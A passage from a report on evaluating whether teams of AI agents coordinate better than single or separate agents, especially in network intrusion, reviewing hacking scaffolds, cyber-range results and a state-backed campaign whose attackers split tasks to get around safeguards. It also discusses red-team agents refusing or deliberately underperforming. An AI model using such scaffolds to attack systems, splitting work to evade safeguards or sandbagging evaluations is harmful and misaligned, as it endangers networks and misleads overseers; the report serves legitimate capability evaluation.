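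In one of the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single run answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average. Five agents who debated their answers reached 71.5%, about 3 points lower than the 74.7% reached by a majority vote among five separate answers.

Some studies compared a team with both a single run and several separate samples. In these studies, the team beat the single run in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared against the separate samples. Most of the 53 were small enough to have been noise. A lead over a single run is therefore poor evidence that coordination helped. The collection leans towards sceptical studies, so these numbers don't measure how often teams fail in general.

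Exactly equal budgets are hard to arrange, but evaluators often don't need them. They can claim a gain if the team beats a baseline that used at least as many tokens, and they can rule one out if a baseline did at least as well as the team without using more tokens. The tokens that agents use to read messages count too. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five agents debate for three rounds, the agents made 15 model calls but used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers.

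### What separate attempts achieve

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$, the chance that a single agent's attempt succeeds, is 10%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 65% with ten independent attempts and 99% with 45. A team of ten that succeeds in 60% of its runs would therefore have six times the success rate of a single agent, but a lower one than ten agents working separately.

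The formula applies when one success is enough and the attacker can recognise it, as in a break-in. It also assumes that attempts are independent, but agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices, as described earlier.

Similar agents tend to succeed on the same tasks and fail on the same tasks. Suppose the average success rate is 10%, but half the tasks have a rate of 20% and the other half are impossible for this model. Ten attempts at each task then solve 45% of them, well short of 65%. If the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, ten attempts solve 10%, and so do a thousand. In general, when $p$ varies between tasks,

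$$E[\,1-(1-p)^n\,] \;\le\; 1-(1-E[p])^n$$

Evaluators need to run the separate agents to measure the baseline, because calculating it from a single agent's average success rate will usually set it too high.

Coordination also helps more when agents make similar choices. If all ten agents in the network example prefer the same route, they succeed 10% of the time when they work separately. A team that spreads them over the ten routes still succeeds every time, so the advantage of coordinating grows from 35 to 90 percentage points.

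Messages can also make agents more alike. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, five agents were unanimous and wrong after debating on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

A simple model from the same paper helps explain when discussion hurts. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability $a$, and an agent with the right answer abandons it with probability $b$. The share of correct agents then moves towards $a/(a+b)$, which is 67% if $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 10%. A team that starts at 50% improves, while one that starts at 80% falls to 76% after one round and keeps falling. Real agents are probably more likely to switch when more of their teammates disagree with them, which the model leaves out. It still suggests why good agents have less to gain from discussion and why a reliable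 test matters. If agents can run an exploit and see that it fails, they seldom drop a right answer for a wrong one, so $b$ falls towards zero and discussion can do little harm.

### The 45-agent search for vulnerabilities

Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents on a shared forum, described earlier, is one of the few to compare a large team of recent agents with agents working separately. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

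| | Agents on the forum | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |
| Tokens per vulnerability, core directories only | about 200,000 | about 310,000 |

The forum group found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities as the separate agents and used about four times as many tokens, so it used about a third as many tokens per vulnerability. But half of its finds lay outside the core directories, where the separate agents weren't looking. Excluding those finds doubles the group's tokens per vulnerability and cuts its efficiency advantage to about 1.5 times. That remaining difference is weak evidence because the separate agents found only 21 vulnerabilities.

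Even this comparison is biased in both directions. The figure of 200,000 counts all the tokens the forum group used, including those outside the core directories, so it overstates how many it needed for each core find. But the group could choose the easiest parts of the core code, while each separate agent had to search its assigned section.

The forum group found 266 vulnerabilities, including 12 of the 21 that the separate agents found. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the separate agents added only nine vulnerabilities to the forum group's total. The forum group was still finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so another 6.5 million tokens would have given it about 64 more. Anyone who had already run the forum group would probably have done better to run it for longer than to add separate agents, unless the nine were in places the group would never have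 searched.

The separate agents used fewer tokens and found less, so by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule the experiment cannot show whether coordination helped. It lacked a baseline of 45 agents with 27 million tokens, the same freedom to roam and no forum. Those agents might all have gone for the same easy bugs and reported them repeatedly, in which case the forum's main benefit would have been preventing duplicate work. Agents on the forum also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, and Anthropic predicts that such teams will eventually do better than uncoordinated searches.

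The model seems to have mattered at least as much as the forum. A forum group on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities.

Searching code for bugs may also be a poor test of what coordination adds to an attack. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when a flaw sits in one piece of code, an agent that reads that piece can find it alone. In a real attack, agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what kind of weakness to look for. Anderson therefore expects attacks to benefit more from coordination than bug searches do, which is plausible, though the bug search can't confirm it.

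### Teams of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic tested the two Opus 5 scaffolds, peers and subagents, on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Ten peers answered 93.6% correctly, 3.1 points more than the best single agent, and made about a third fewer errors. The subagent scaffold scored 2.8 points above a single agent with 10 million tokens.

The teams were also much faster than that single agent. Five peers were 5.6 times as fast, and doubling the team to ten raised this only to 5.9 times. Five agents can be more than five times as fast because they could use fewer tokens in total than the single agent. Each team member had a limit of 1 million tokens, so the five could use at most 5 million.

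The extra speed and accuracy cost money. Anthropic found that the cost per question rose with the number of agents and concluded that teams reach a given score faster but at a higher price. Its cost estimates assume perfect caching, so actual costs would probably be higher.

Earlier Claude models show leads of a similar size on BrowseComp. The Opus 4.6 figures below come from Anthropic's system card for that model, and the Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 figures come from a summary by R&D World (2026). Set-ups changed between releases, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

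| Model | Single agent | Team | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |
| Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 |

For Opus 5, Anthropic ran a single agent with a budget as large as the ten-agent team's, a control that many studies omit. But it reports no baseline of ten agents that don't communicate, so any advantage the team has could come from dividing the budget rather than from coordination. In its standard BrowseComp test, Anthropic compacts a single agent's history whenever it reaches 200,000 tokens, so an agent that spends 10 million may end up working from summaries of summaries. A team member with 1 million tokens would have its history compacted far fewer times.

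Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the text its sender read, so an agent that has read everything and uses it perfectly gains nothing from teammates. In their experiments, single agents matched or beat teams with the same budget of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. By the same argument, teams should catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long history. If poor use of a long history explains the 3.1 points, ten separate agents with short histories and a majority vote might have gained most of them too.

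In ProgramBench, agents receive a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic graded the code at intervals on 166 tasks. Five peer agents reached an average of 60% of hidden tests passed 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, but they used more tokens, which complicates the comparison. The subagent scaffold was mostly between the two in speed and had the highest final score.

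Every agent had 1 million tokens, so the five peers had up to five times the single agent's budget. That extra budget alone could raise the score. In another section of the system card, Anthropic reports giving a single Opus 5 agent five sessions in a row, each with a fresh limit of 1 million tokens and the code from the session before. Its score rose from 83% after the first session to 93% after the fifth. The team tests used a pre-release version of the model, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But if a team scores less than 10 points above a single session, its only advantage over one agent that keeps going may be speed.

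A team can also be worth building because it is cheaper. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 as a planner, with the cheaper Sonnet 5 doing the work, reached 96% of Fable 5's own BrowseComp performance at 46% of the cost. To call this a coordination gain, we'd need to know how Fable 5 performs alone when limited to 46% of its usual cost. It might also come close to 96% of its full performance, since returns diminish as budgets grow.

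### Losses on sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison that includes both baselines, a single agent and separate agents. They compared these with a team under an orchestrator, a team of peers who debated, and a hybrid of the two. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, and gave every arrangement the same prompts, tools and total budget. The table gives average results for five of the benchmarks. The last column shows the result of the best team that communicated minus that of the better baseline.

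| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Best communicating team | Coordination gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | about 8 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% (peers) | 3.5 |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% (peers) | 2.9 |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −1.1 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −22.2 |

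Kim and colleagues report the financial result as an improvement of 80.8% because they compare the orchestrator's team with a single agent. The team led the single agent by 28 points, but separate agents achieved about 20 of those points without exchanging messages. The remaining 8 may still overstate the benefit of coordination. Kim and colleagues' software joined the separate agents' outputs without checking them against one another, and a better way of combining them might have raised their score.

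The financial questions suited teams because the work split easily by source. One agent could read regulatory news, another the company's official filings, and a third reports on its operations, while a single agent worked through the same sources one by one and covered less.

Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at crafting objects in Minecraft, by 39% to 70% in relative terms. In this task, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team under an orchestrator had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. Messages between the agents used up tokens that they needed for the task.

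Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The evidence for this threshold is mixed. It held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in one check, but the statistical term behind it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of effects tested. The office tasks don't fit the threshold, since peers gained 3.5 points there from a starting point of 63%.

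These models were from 2025 or earlier and had tiny token budgets. An average trial used 4,800 tokens, or 1,200 for each member of a team of four. The single Opus 5 agent on BrowseComp could use about 2,000 times as many tokens as a whole trial. A few messages can leave an agent that has 1,200 tokens with too few to do its task, but they make no noticeable difference to an agent with a million.

The 2026 results change part of the picture. Opus 5 teams gained 3 points where a single agent already scored about 90%, so 45% is not a general ceiling. Team size has changed even more. Kim and colleagues expected agents in teams of more than three or four to run short of budget, because the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their formula gives 157 turns for a team of ten and about 7 for a single agent. Their reasoning holds for a fixed budget, but recent projects have given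 each new agent its own budget.

Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean shows what a team can achieve with such a budget. The work split into 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab, and took about six billion output tokens, according to Anthropic. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without a break would have needed almost two years to produce that many tokens, while the team finished in 11 days. Nobody has run a single agent on a project like this for comparison, but the result would hardly matter to an attacker with a deadline.

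Large teams can be less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in web development was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. A team of 20 may still finish more work than a team of eight, but with more tokens spent on each part.

None of these newer results concerns a strictly sequential task. The reason teams do worse on such tasks doesn't depend much on the model, because no agent can begin step two without the result of step one. A stronger model may recognise that a task isn't worth dividing and leave it to one agent, which would reduce the loss to a few messages of overhead but wouldn't produce a gain over a single agent. The 16 agents that all hit the same bug while compiling Linux were stuck in a similar way, and they ran on a 2026 model.

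The larger problem is that the studies with both baselines mostly used old or small models, while tests of the newest models tend to leave out the separate agents. I expect a comparison with both baselines on current models to show that coordination helps on work that divides well, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

### Choosing tasks that can reveal coordination

Coordination helps most when agents can work on parts of a task at the same time and a discovery in one part changes what the others should do. Separate agents do just as well if the parts never affect one another, and one agent is enough if the parts must be done in sequence. In other cases, a team also benefits if there is too much material for one agent to keep track of, if time is short, or if agents can test what their teammates tell them. Planning can help a lot when the parts of an attack depend on one another.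 In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that an explicit planner raised completion of a simulated joint attack up to sevenfold.

In many standard benchmarks, every agent reads the same question and has the same tools, so messages between agents can't add information and can only save a teammate some work. Evaluators who find no gain from a team on such a benchmark have learned little about how the team would do in an attack.

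Another option is to build a task that only a coordinated team can complete. Suppose a practice network has eight machines, each holding one piece of a key. An agent needs an hour to open a machine, and the run lasts two hours. A single agent gets two pieces, and eight separate agents each get one or two, so neither baseline can assemble the key. A team of eight can collect all the pieces in the first hour and combine them in the second, so any success is a gain from coordination.

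Success on this task would show that the agents can coordinate, but it would be weak evidence of how much more dangerous coordination makes them, because real networks rarely hide a key in eight pieces. To measure the added danger, evaluators need a realistic network where, for example, a password from one machine opens another, with a time limit based on how fast defenders usually respond. The artificial task is still a useful first check, because if a team fails it, the scaffold probably needs work before evaluators draw conclusions from the team's results on the realistic network.

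A team's gain over separate agents can also mislead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five Llama agents a hidden-profile task, like the one Anthropic used to test how well agents pool private facts. After a debate they were right 18.2% of the time, while a vote among 30 separate answers, using nearly the same number of tokens, was right only 1.0% of the time. The debate gained 17 points but still scored below the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four options. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the teammates' messages with messages about unrelated questions, the score rose to 24.8%. The real messages mostly reinforced the shared mistake, and almost anything that distracted the agents from it helped. Evaluators can use the same control to test a red team. If the team does as well with irrelevant messages as with real ones, its members aren't using what they tell one another.

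The task must also be hard enough for a team to show an advantage. A single Opus 5 agent already answers about 90% of BrowseComp, so no team can lead it by more than about 10 points. A task that the best baseline completes about 30% of the time leaves far more room for improvement. It also makes the test cheaper, because larger gains take fewer runs to detect. Evaluators need about 40 runs of each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%, but about 350 for a rise from 30% to 40%.

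Evaluators can also check their setup with one task where coordination can't help, such as a strict sequence of steps that fits easily into one agent's context window. A well-built team should do about as well on it as a single agent, by letting one member do the work. If the team does much worse, the scaffold is probably forcing the agents to divide work that one of them should do alone. If it does much better, the evaluators should look for a mistake in the comparison, such as giving the team extra guesses or tokens.

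## What have teams of agents achieved in cybersecurity evaluations?

Researchers have built more team scaffolds for hacking than for any other kind of attack. Most of these researchers were trying to get a high score rather than measure coordination, so a team's lead over a single agent may also come from better tools, longer runs or knowledge the researchers supplied. The best clues to what made the difference come from tests in which researchers removed one part of a scaffold at a time.

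### A planner and its specialists

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) built HPTSA, one of the earliest teams of hacking agents, to fix two weaknesses of single agents. Web pages quickly filled an agent's context window, and an agent that had started on one type of attack had trouble going back to try another.

HPTSA gives these jobs to different agents. A planner explores a website and decides which pages and types of flaw look promising. A manager then picks a specialist, reads its findings, and either sends it back with more detailed instructions or tries another. There are six specialists: four for particular types of web attack, one that operates a vulnerability scanner, and a generalist. Each has its own prompt and tools, and five or six documents about its subject.

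The test used 14 vulnerabilities in open-source web software. A "zero-day" is normally a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. These flaws were already public, but only since GPT-4's training data ended, and the researchers did not tell the agents about them. With GPT-4 in every role, the team exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of individual attempts. A single GPT-4 agent succeeded in about 4%. (*AutoPentest* (2025) cites 15 vulnerabilities and a 53% success rate, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.)

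Zhu and colleagues found that replacing the specialists with generalists halved the team's success rate per attempt, as did removing the documents. When they removed the planner and manager and called specialists at random, the rate fell to one-thirteenth of the full team's. Five attempts at each of 14 vulnerabilities make 70 runs, and the published rates are consistent with 13 successes for the full team, three for the single agent and one for the randomly called specialists. The full team's lead is therefore probably real, but the gap between the single agent and the randomly called specialists could easily be chance.

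The documents are a more likely confounder than the team's larger budget, because a single agent could read them too. The budget probably doesn't explain most of the team's lead. A team run cost $4.39 on average, compared with $3.52 for a single agent in an earlier study, although that agent had a description of the flaw.

### Leaving the commands to software

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, studied attacks that cross many machines. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and first tried existing approaches. The best of these, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 a command line and a prompt written with a security expert, obtained a target, such as a protected file or control of a key machine, on only three of the 40 networks. When the researchers examined some of the networks more closely, they found that roughly half or more of the actions such agents attempted were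 irrelevant to the goal. The agents also often got the commands for relevant actions wrong.

In Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out. Ordinary software carries out the tasks, so the model doesn't write the commands itself. The model can also query a database of everything the attack has discovered and a service that finds possible routes to a target, so it doesn't have to keep this information in its context window.

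With the same model, Incalmo obtained at least one target on 37 of the 40 networks within five attempts. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. It obtained every target on only nine networks, partly because the model sometimes stopped after obtaining one.

Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo with parts removed on ten of the networks. Without the high-level tasks, none of ten models succeeded on any network. Without direct access to the database and the route service, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Small models with Incalmo did better than large models with a command line.

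Singer and colleagues call the programs that carry out the tasks "agents", but these programs don't use a language model. Incalmo is therefore closer to a single agent with very good tools than to a team. When the researchers replaced all five programs with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. When they replaced only the program that moves between machines, it still succeeded on all three. This pattern would be expected if every task has to succeed for the attack to work, but each replacement agent had only ten steps per task, so the test provides little evidence about how a well-equipped team would perform.

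The gain also depended on what the researchers had put into the software. They built both the networks and the library of attacks, and the networks contained only known vulnerabilities. When other researchers later ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on a real university network, it stalled during early scanning and found nothing.

Newer models may need less of this help. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested model-driven attackers on several sets of simulated networks, including eight scenarios from Singer and colleagues' benchmark. Without active defenders, the attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time, and the choice of model mattered more than anything else. With older models, Singer and colleagues had found instead that the high-level tasks mattered more than the model's size.

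### Beside professionals on a live network

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten security professionals to spend up to ten hours each looking for vulnerabilities in a real network, which belonged to a university computer science department and had about 8,000 machines. They gave AI agents the same task.

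Their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that can start any number of subagents. A separate module writes a prompt for each subagent's task, and another checks findings before ARTEMIS submits them. The supervisor keeps a task list and notes. It works in sessions, summarising its progress and clearing its context before it continues, so it can run for much longer than most agents.

Participants earned points for each vulnerability's severity, from 1 for informational to 8 for critical, and for its technical complexity, with a deduction if they confirmed the flaw without exploiting it. One ARTEMIS set-up, which used several models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents, scored 95.2 points and beat nine of the ten professionals. The other, which used GPT-5 throughout, scored 53.2 and beat five of them.

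Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in two existing single-agent scaffolds, Codex and CyAgent, which allows a comparison with the model held fixed:

| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Working time | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 10 hours counted | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | Under 20 minutes | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Up to about 2 hours | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The scores suggest that the scaffold has a large effect, but ARTEMIS found only two more valid vulnerabilities than the others, and each set-up ran only once. ARTEMIS also worked far longer. Codex could have run 30 times in a row in ten hours, and those runs might have found the same four vulnerabilities each time or more than ARTEMIS in total. ARTEMIS clearly keeps GPT-5 working for longer, but subagents working together may explain little of its lead.

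The difference between the two ARTEMIS set-ups is also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute it to gaps in security knowledge between Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but the two models scored about the same in CyAgent (23.6 and 19.4). So the mixture of supervisors may have helped, or the better set-up may have scored higher by chance.

Parallel work did have one visible advantage. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sent a subagent to investigate, while one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Up to eight subagents ran at once, though the average was below three. But ARTEMIS could move on too quickly. It reported minor flaws in a remote-access tool but missed a critical one that 80% of the professionals found.

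Afterwards, the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. It found all four when the hints were strong enough. The agents could exploit these flaws but mainly had trouble spotting them, so the main result understates what an attacker with some knowledge of the network could do with ARTEMIS. On the other hand, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

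ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench's hacking challenges and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. They had not expected a gain, because each challenge involves a single machine and needs little long-term planning. Evaluators who tested ARTEMIS only on Cybench would have concluded that the scaffold made no difference.

### Removing one component at a time

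Another team did achieve a large gain on Cybench. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that looks for flaws in source code and then tries to exploit them. An analysis agent proposes vulnerabilities, and a critic rejects those without enough evidence. For each remaining one, a planner writes a list of steps, a validator checks the next command, an execution agent runs it in a sandbox, and an evaluator explains the result to the planner. This loop repeats up to 20 times. A long-term memory carries typical patterns of flaws, strategies that worked and commands that failed from one task to the next.

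Co-RedTeam solved 63.7% of Cybench with Gemini 3 Pro, while the better of two single agents using the same model solved 47.8%. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure the effect of removing each component. The table also includes results on BountyBench's task of exploiting flaws in real software and on CyberGym, in which agents must reproduce known vulnerabilities.

| Version | Cybench | BountyBench | CyberGym |
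|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 59.1% | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| No security documents | 55.2% | 52.5% | 30.2% |
| No validator | 52.3% | 42.5% | 28.3% |
| No long-term memory | 50.0% | 40.0% | 22.6% |
| No code browser | 47.5% | 42.5% | 27.9% |
| No running of code | 17.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Better single agent | 31.8% | 42.5% | 16.9% |

Performance fell by far the most when the ability to run code and see the result was removed, as one would expect from Naptime. A single agent can have that ability too, along with a code browser, documents and a memory. The validator is the only separate agent in the table, and removing it lowered performance by between 3 and 17.5 points. But He and colleagues removed the check along with the agent, so a single agent that had to check its own commands might recover some of the loss.

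Memory is the most important factor in interpreting the team's lead. Without memory, the team did slightly worse than the better single agent on BountyBench and kept about two-thirds of its lead on Cybench. The memory also started with material from security databases and human experts, which the single agents didn't have. In a separate test on CyberGym, success rose over a long series of tasks when the memory could grow, and levelled off early when it couldn't. Real attackers would also learn from one target to the next, so a test that wipes an agent's memory after every task may underestimate them.

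Co-RedTeam took about as long per task as the single agents, which makes a huge difference in token use less likely, though still possible. It was much weaker at finding flaws without a hint. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about one in seven of the vulnerabilities it reported on BountyBench's detection tasks was correct.

Here is how the four scaffolds compare, with the baseline that would do most to clarify each result:

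| Scaffold | Division of labour | Result against a single agent | Most useful missing baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPTSA | Planner, manager and six specialists | 18% against about 4% of attempts | A single agent with the specialists' documents |
| Incalmo | One model plans, software acts | 37 against 3 of 40 networks | Model-driven helpers with more than ten steps per task |
| ARTEMIS | Supervisor, subagents and a checker | 6 against 4 valid findings | Codex, restarted for ten hours |
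| Co-RedTeam | Separate roles for finding and exploiting flaws | 63.7% against 47.8% on Cybench | A single agent with the same memory and checks |

None of the four compared its team with the same number of agents working separately, using the same tools and total token budget, so none measured how much coordination helped.

### One agent on the cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute has tested much newer models on its cyber ranges, which are practice networks for long attacks. *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and *Cooling Tower* simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The attacker starts with initial access, and no one defends the network.

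The runs on *The Last Ones* that McFadyen and colleagues analysed used one agent in a standard ReAct loop, with hacking tools and compaction. Each model made five attempts, but these shared no information, so they don't amount to a team. UK AISI doesn't appear to have published a team version of either range.

One agent was enough to complete both *The Last Ones* and *Cooling Tower*. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in six of ten attempts and *Cooling Tower* in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in three of ten. The agents could use up to 100 million tokens.

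In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a harder range, *Zero Energy*, which has stronger security and no attack route planted by its designers. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 uninterrupted runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

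GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run. The models began on a single attack machine with no login credentials. This suggests one agent, as on *The Last Ones*, though an agent could have started subagents on that machine.

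The range was easier than its designers had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team was monitoring them, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. UK AISI still considers the results a lower bound on these models' abilities, and says that better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

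### Turning a range into a team test

Developers rarely test teams of agents. In August 2026, the only multi-agent evaluations Anderson found in developers' system cards were those for Claude Opus 5 and the Vending Bench Arena test, in which agents run competing businesses.

To adapt a range, evaluators would first have to choose a token budget, because it determines whether a single agent or a set of separate agents is the harder baseline to beat. On *The Last Ones*, for example, a single GPT-5.5 agent with up to 100 million tokens succeeded about 30% of the time. If five agents share 100 million tokens, each has 20 million, which is less than any model has needed to complete this range. Five separate agents would probably all fail, so the team would have to beat the single agent's 30%. If each agent has its own 100 million tokens and the attempts are independent, at least one of five separate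 agents would succeed about 83% of the time, so the team would have to beat 83%.

Each separate agent would need its own copy of the network, so that none could use files or open connections left behind by another. The team needs a single shared network, where its members can use one another's discoveries but can also interfere with one another's work. Evaluators should score the milestones the team reaches as a whole, since the agent that finds a password may not be the one that uses it.

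*The Last Ones* is a chain of steps, which limits how much agents can do in parallel. *Zero Energy* may suit teams better. Models solved it by forming hypotheses, designing experiments and combining what they learned from different systems, and a team could test several hypotheses at once. But GPT-6.2 Astra already solves it every time, so a team of Astra agents could only be faster or cheaper. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol would be more informative. If a team of Sol agents solved *Zero Energy* and separate Sol agents with the same total budget failed, coordination would be the likely reason.

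Adding a defender also makes a range harder. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a defending agent on Claude Opus 4.6 kept attackers out of all 15 machines in one scenario. In another, it tripled the time they needed and reduced the number of machines they compromised by 45%. Defenders would also reveal a disadvantage of using teams. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Ten agents would probably make more noise than one, but they could also finish before anyone responds.

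Team tests will need many repetitions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, found that results varied a lot between runs and that agents struggled with long chains of actions after the first break-in. Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on *Zero Energy*, 40 runs of one agent would cost less than $7,000.

### How a real attacker divided the work

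At least one group of attackers was using several agents in 2025. That November, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* reports that the campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and that an AI model ran most of the intrusion.

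*Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the attackers built an orchestration framework around a commercial coding agent. According to Anderson, Claude broke the work into smaller tasks and Claude subagents carried them out, which is the hierarchy described earlier.

The attackers split the tasks partly to get around safeguards, so the campaign doesn't show that a team hacks better than one agent. It does show that a capable attacker will put in the work to build such a scaffold. Evaluators whose red team represents a state-backed group should therefore give it at least an orchestrator with subagents, built on a good coding agent, and let people step in when the agents get stuck. This would only match what one group had in 2025, with that year's models.

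The number of targets also matters, because an attacker with 30 possible victims doesn't need to break into any particular one. If a scaffold has a 10% chance of breaking into each organisation, and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. Separate agents or teams can attack different organisations without communicating. An evaluator who tests one network and sees a 10% success rate could easily underestimate the threat.

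## Will the agents play the attacker they are asked to play?

The people behind GTG-1002 wanted their attack to work, but the agents in a red team run on models trained to avoid causing harm, so even a skilled team with a good scaffold may attack with less than its full ability. Its agents may refuse the task, drift from the attacker's role back to cooperation, or deliberately do worse than they can.

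A table of scores doesn't show why a team failed. Suppose four teams each attack a practice network ten times and never get in. In the first team, the orchestrator declines the task every time. In the second, the agents start an attack but end up writing security advice for the network's owner. The third team finds a working password and deliberately doesn't use it. The fourth tries everything it can think of but lacks the skill. All four score 0 out of 10, but only the fourth result is good evidence that the model can't carry out the attack.

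### One refusal can end a run

How much damage a refusal does depends on which agent refuses. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, gave harmful tasks to teams built on three frameworks and recorded who stopped each run. These are their results on AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen3 30B in every role:

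| Framework and model | Planner's refusal ended the run | Subagent's refusal ended the run | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, GPT-4o | 78.7% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-4o | 87.4% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Magentic, GPT-4o | 3.5% | 52.0% | 16.5% |
| LangGraph, Qwen3 | 42.5% | 37.8% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI Agents, Qwen3 | 5.5% | 59.1% | 11.8% |
| Magentic, Qwen3 | 0.0% | 81.9% | 1.6% |

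These refusals remove most of the data from a capability test, though a developer would want them in an ordinary product. With GPT-4o in LangGraph, the planner stopped nearly four runs in five, so those runs don't show what the subagents could have done. An evaluator who read only the subagents' transcripts would find few refusals, because most subagents never started work.

A language model assigned these labels, and both tested models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current teams. But the same model on the same tasks refused mostly as a planner in one framework and mostly as a subagent in another, so evaluators need to check every role for refusals.

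Refusals can also make a coordination gain look like a loss. Suppose an orchestrator refuses half the time and its team succeeds in 80% of the runs the orchestrator accepts, so the team scores 40%. Five separate agents also refuse half the time, and each succeeds in 20% of the attempts it accepts. If they refuse and fail independently, at least one of the five succeeds 41% of the time, so coordination appears not to help. Without refusals, the team would lead by 80% to 67%. Copies of one model probably refuse in the same runs, though. If all five always refuse together, at least one succeeds 34% of the time, and the team keeps a lead of 6 points.

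A peer team has no orchestrator whose refusal would stop the whole attack, but refusals by its members can still stop it. If an attack needs all ten members and each refuses 5% of the time, independently of the others, the full team takes part in only about 60% of runs.

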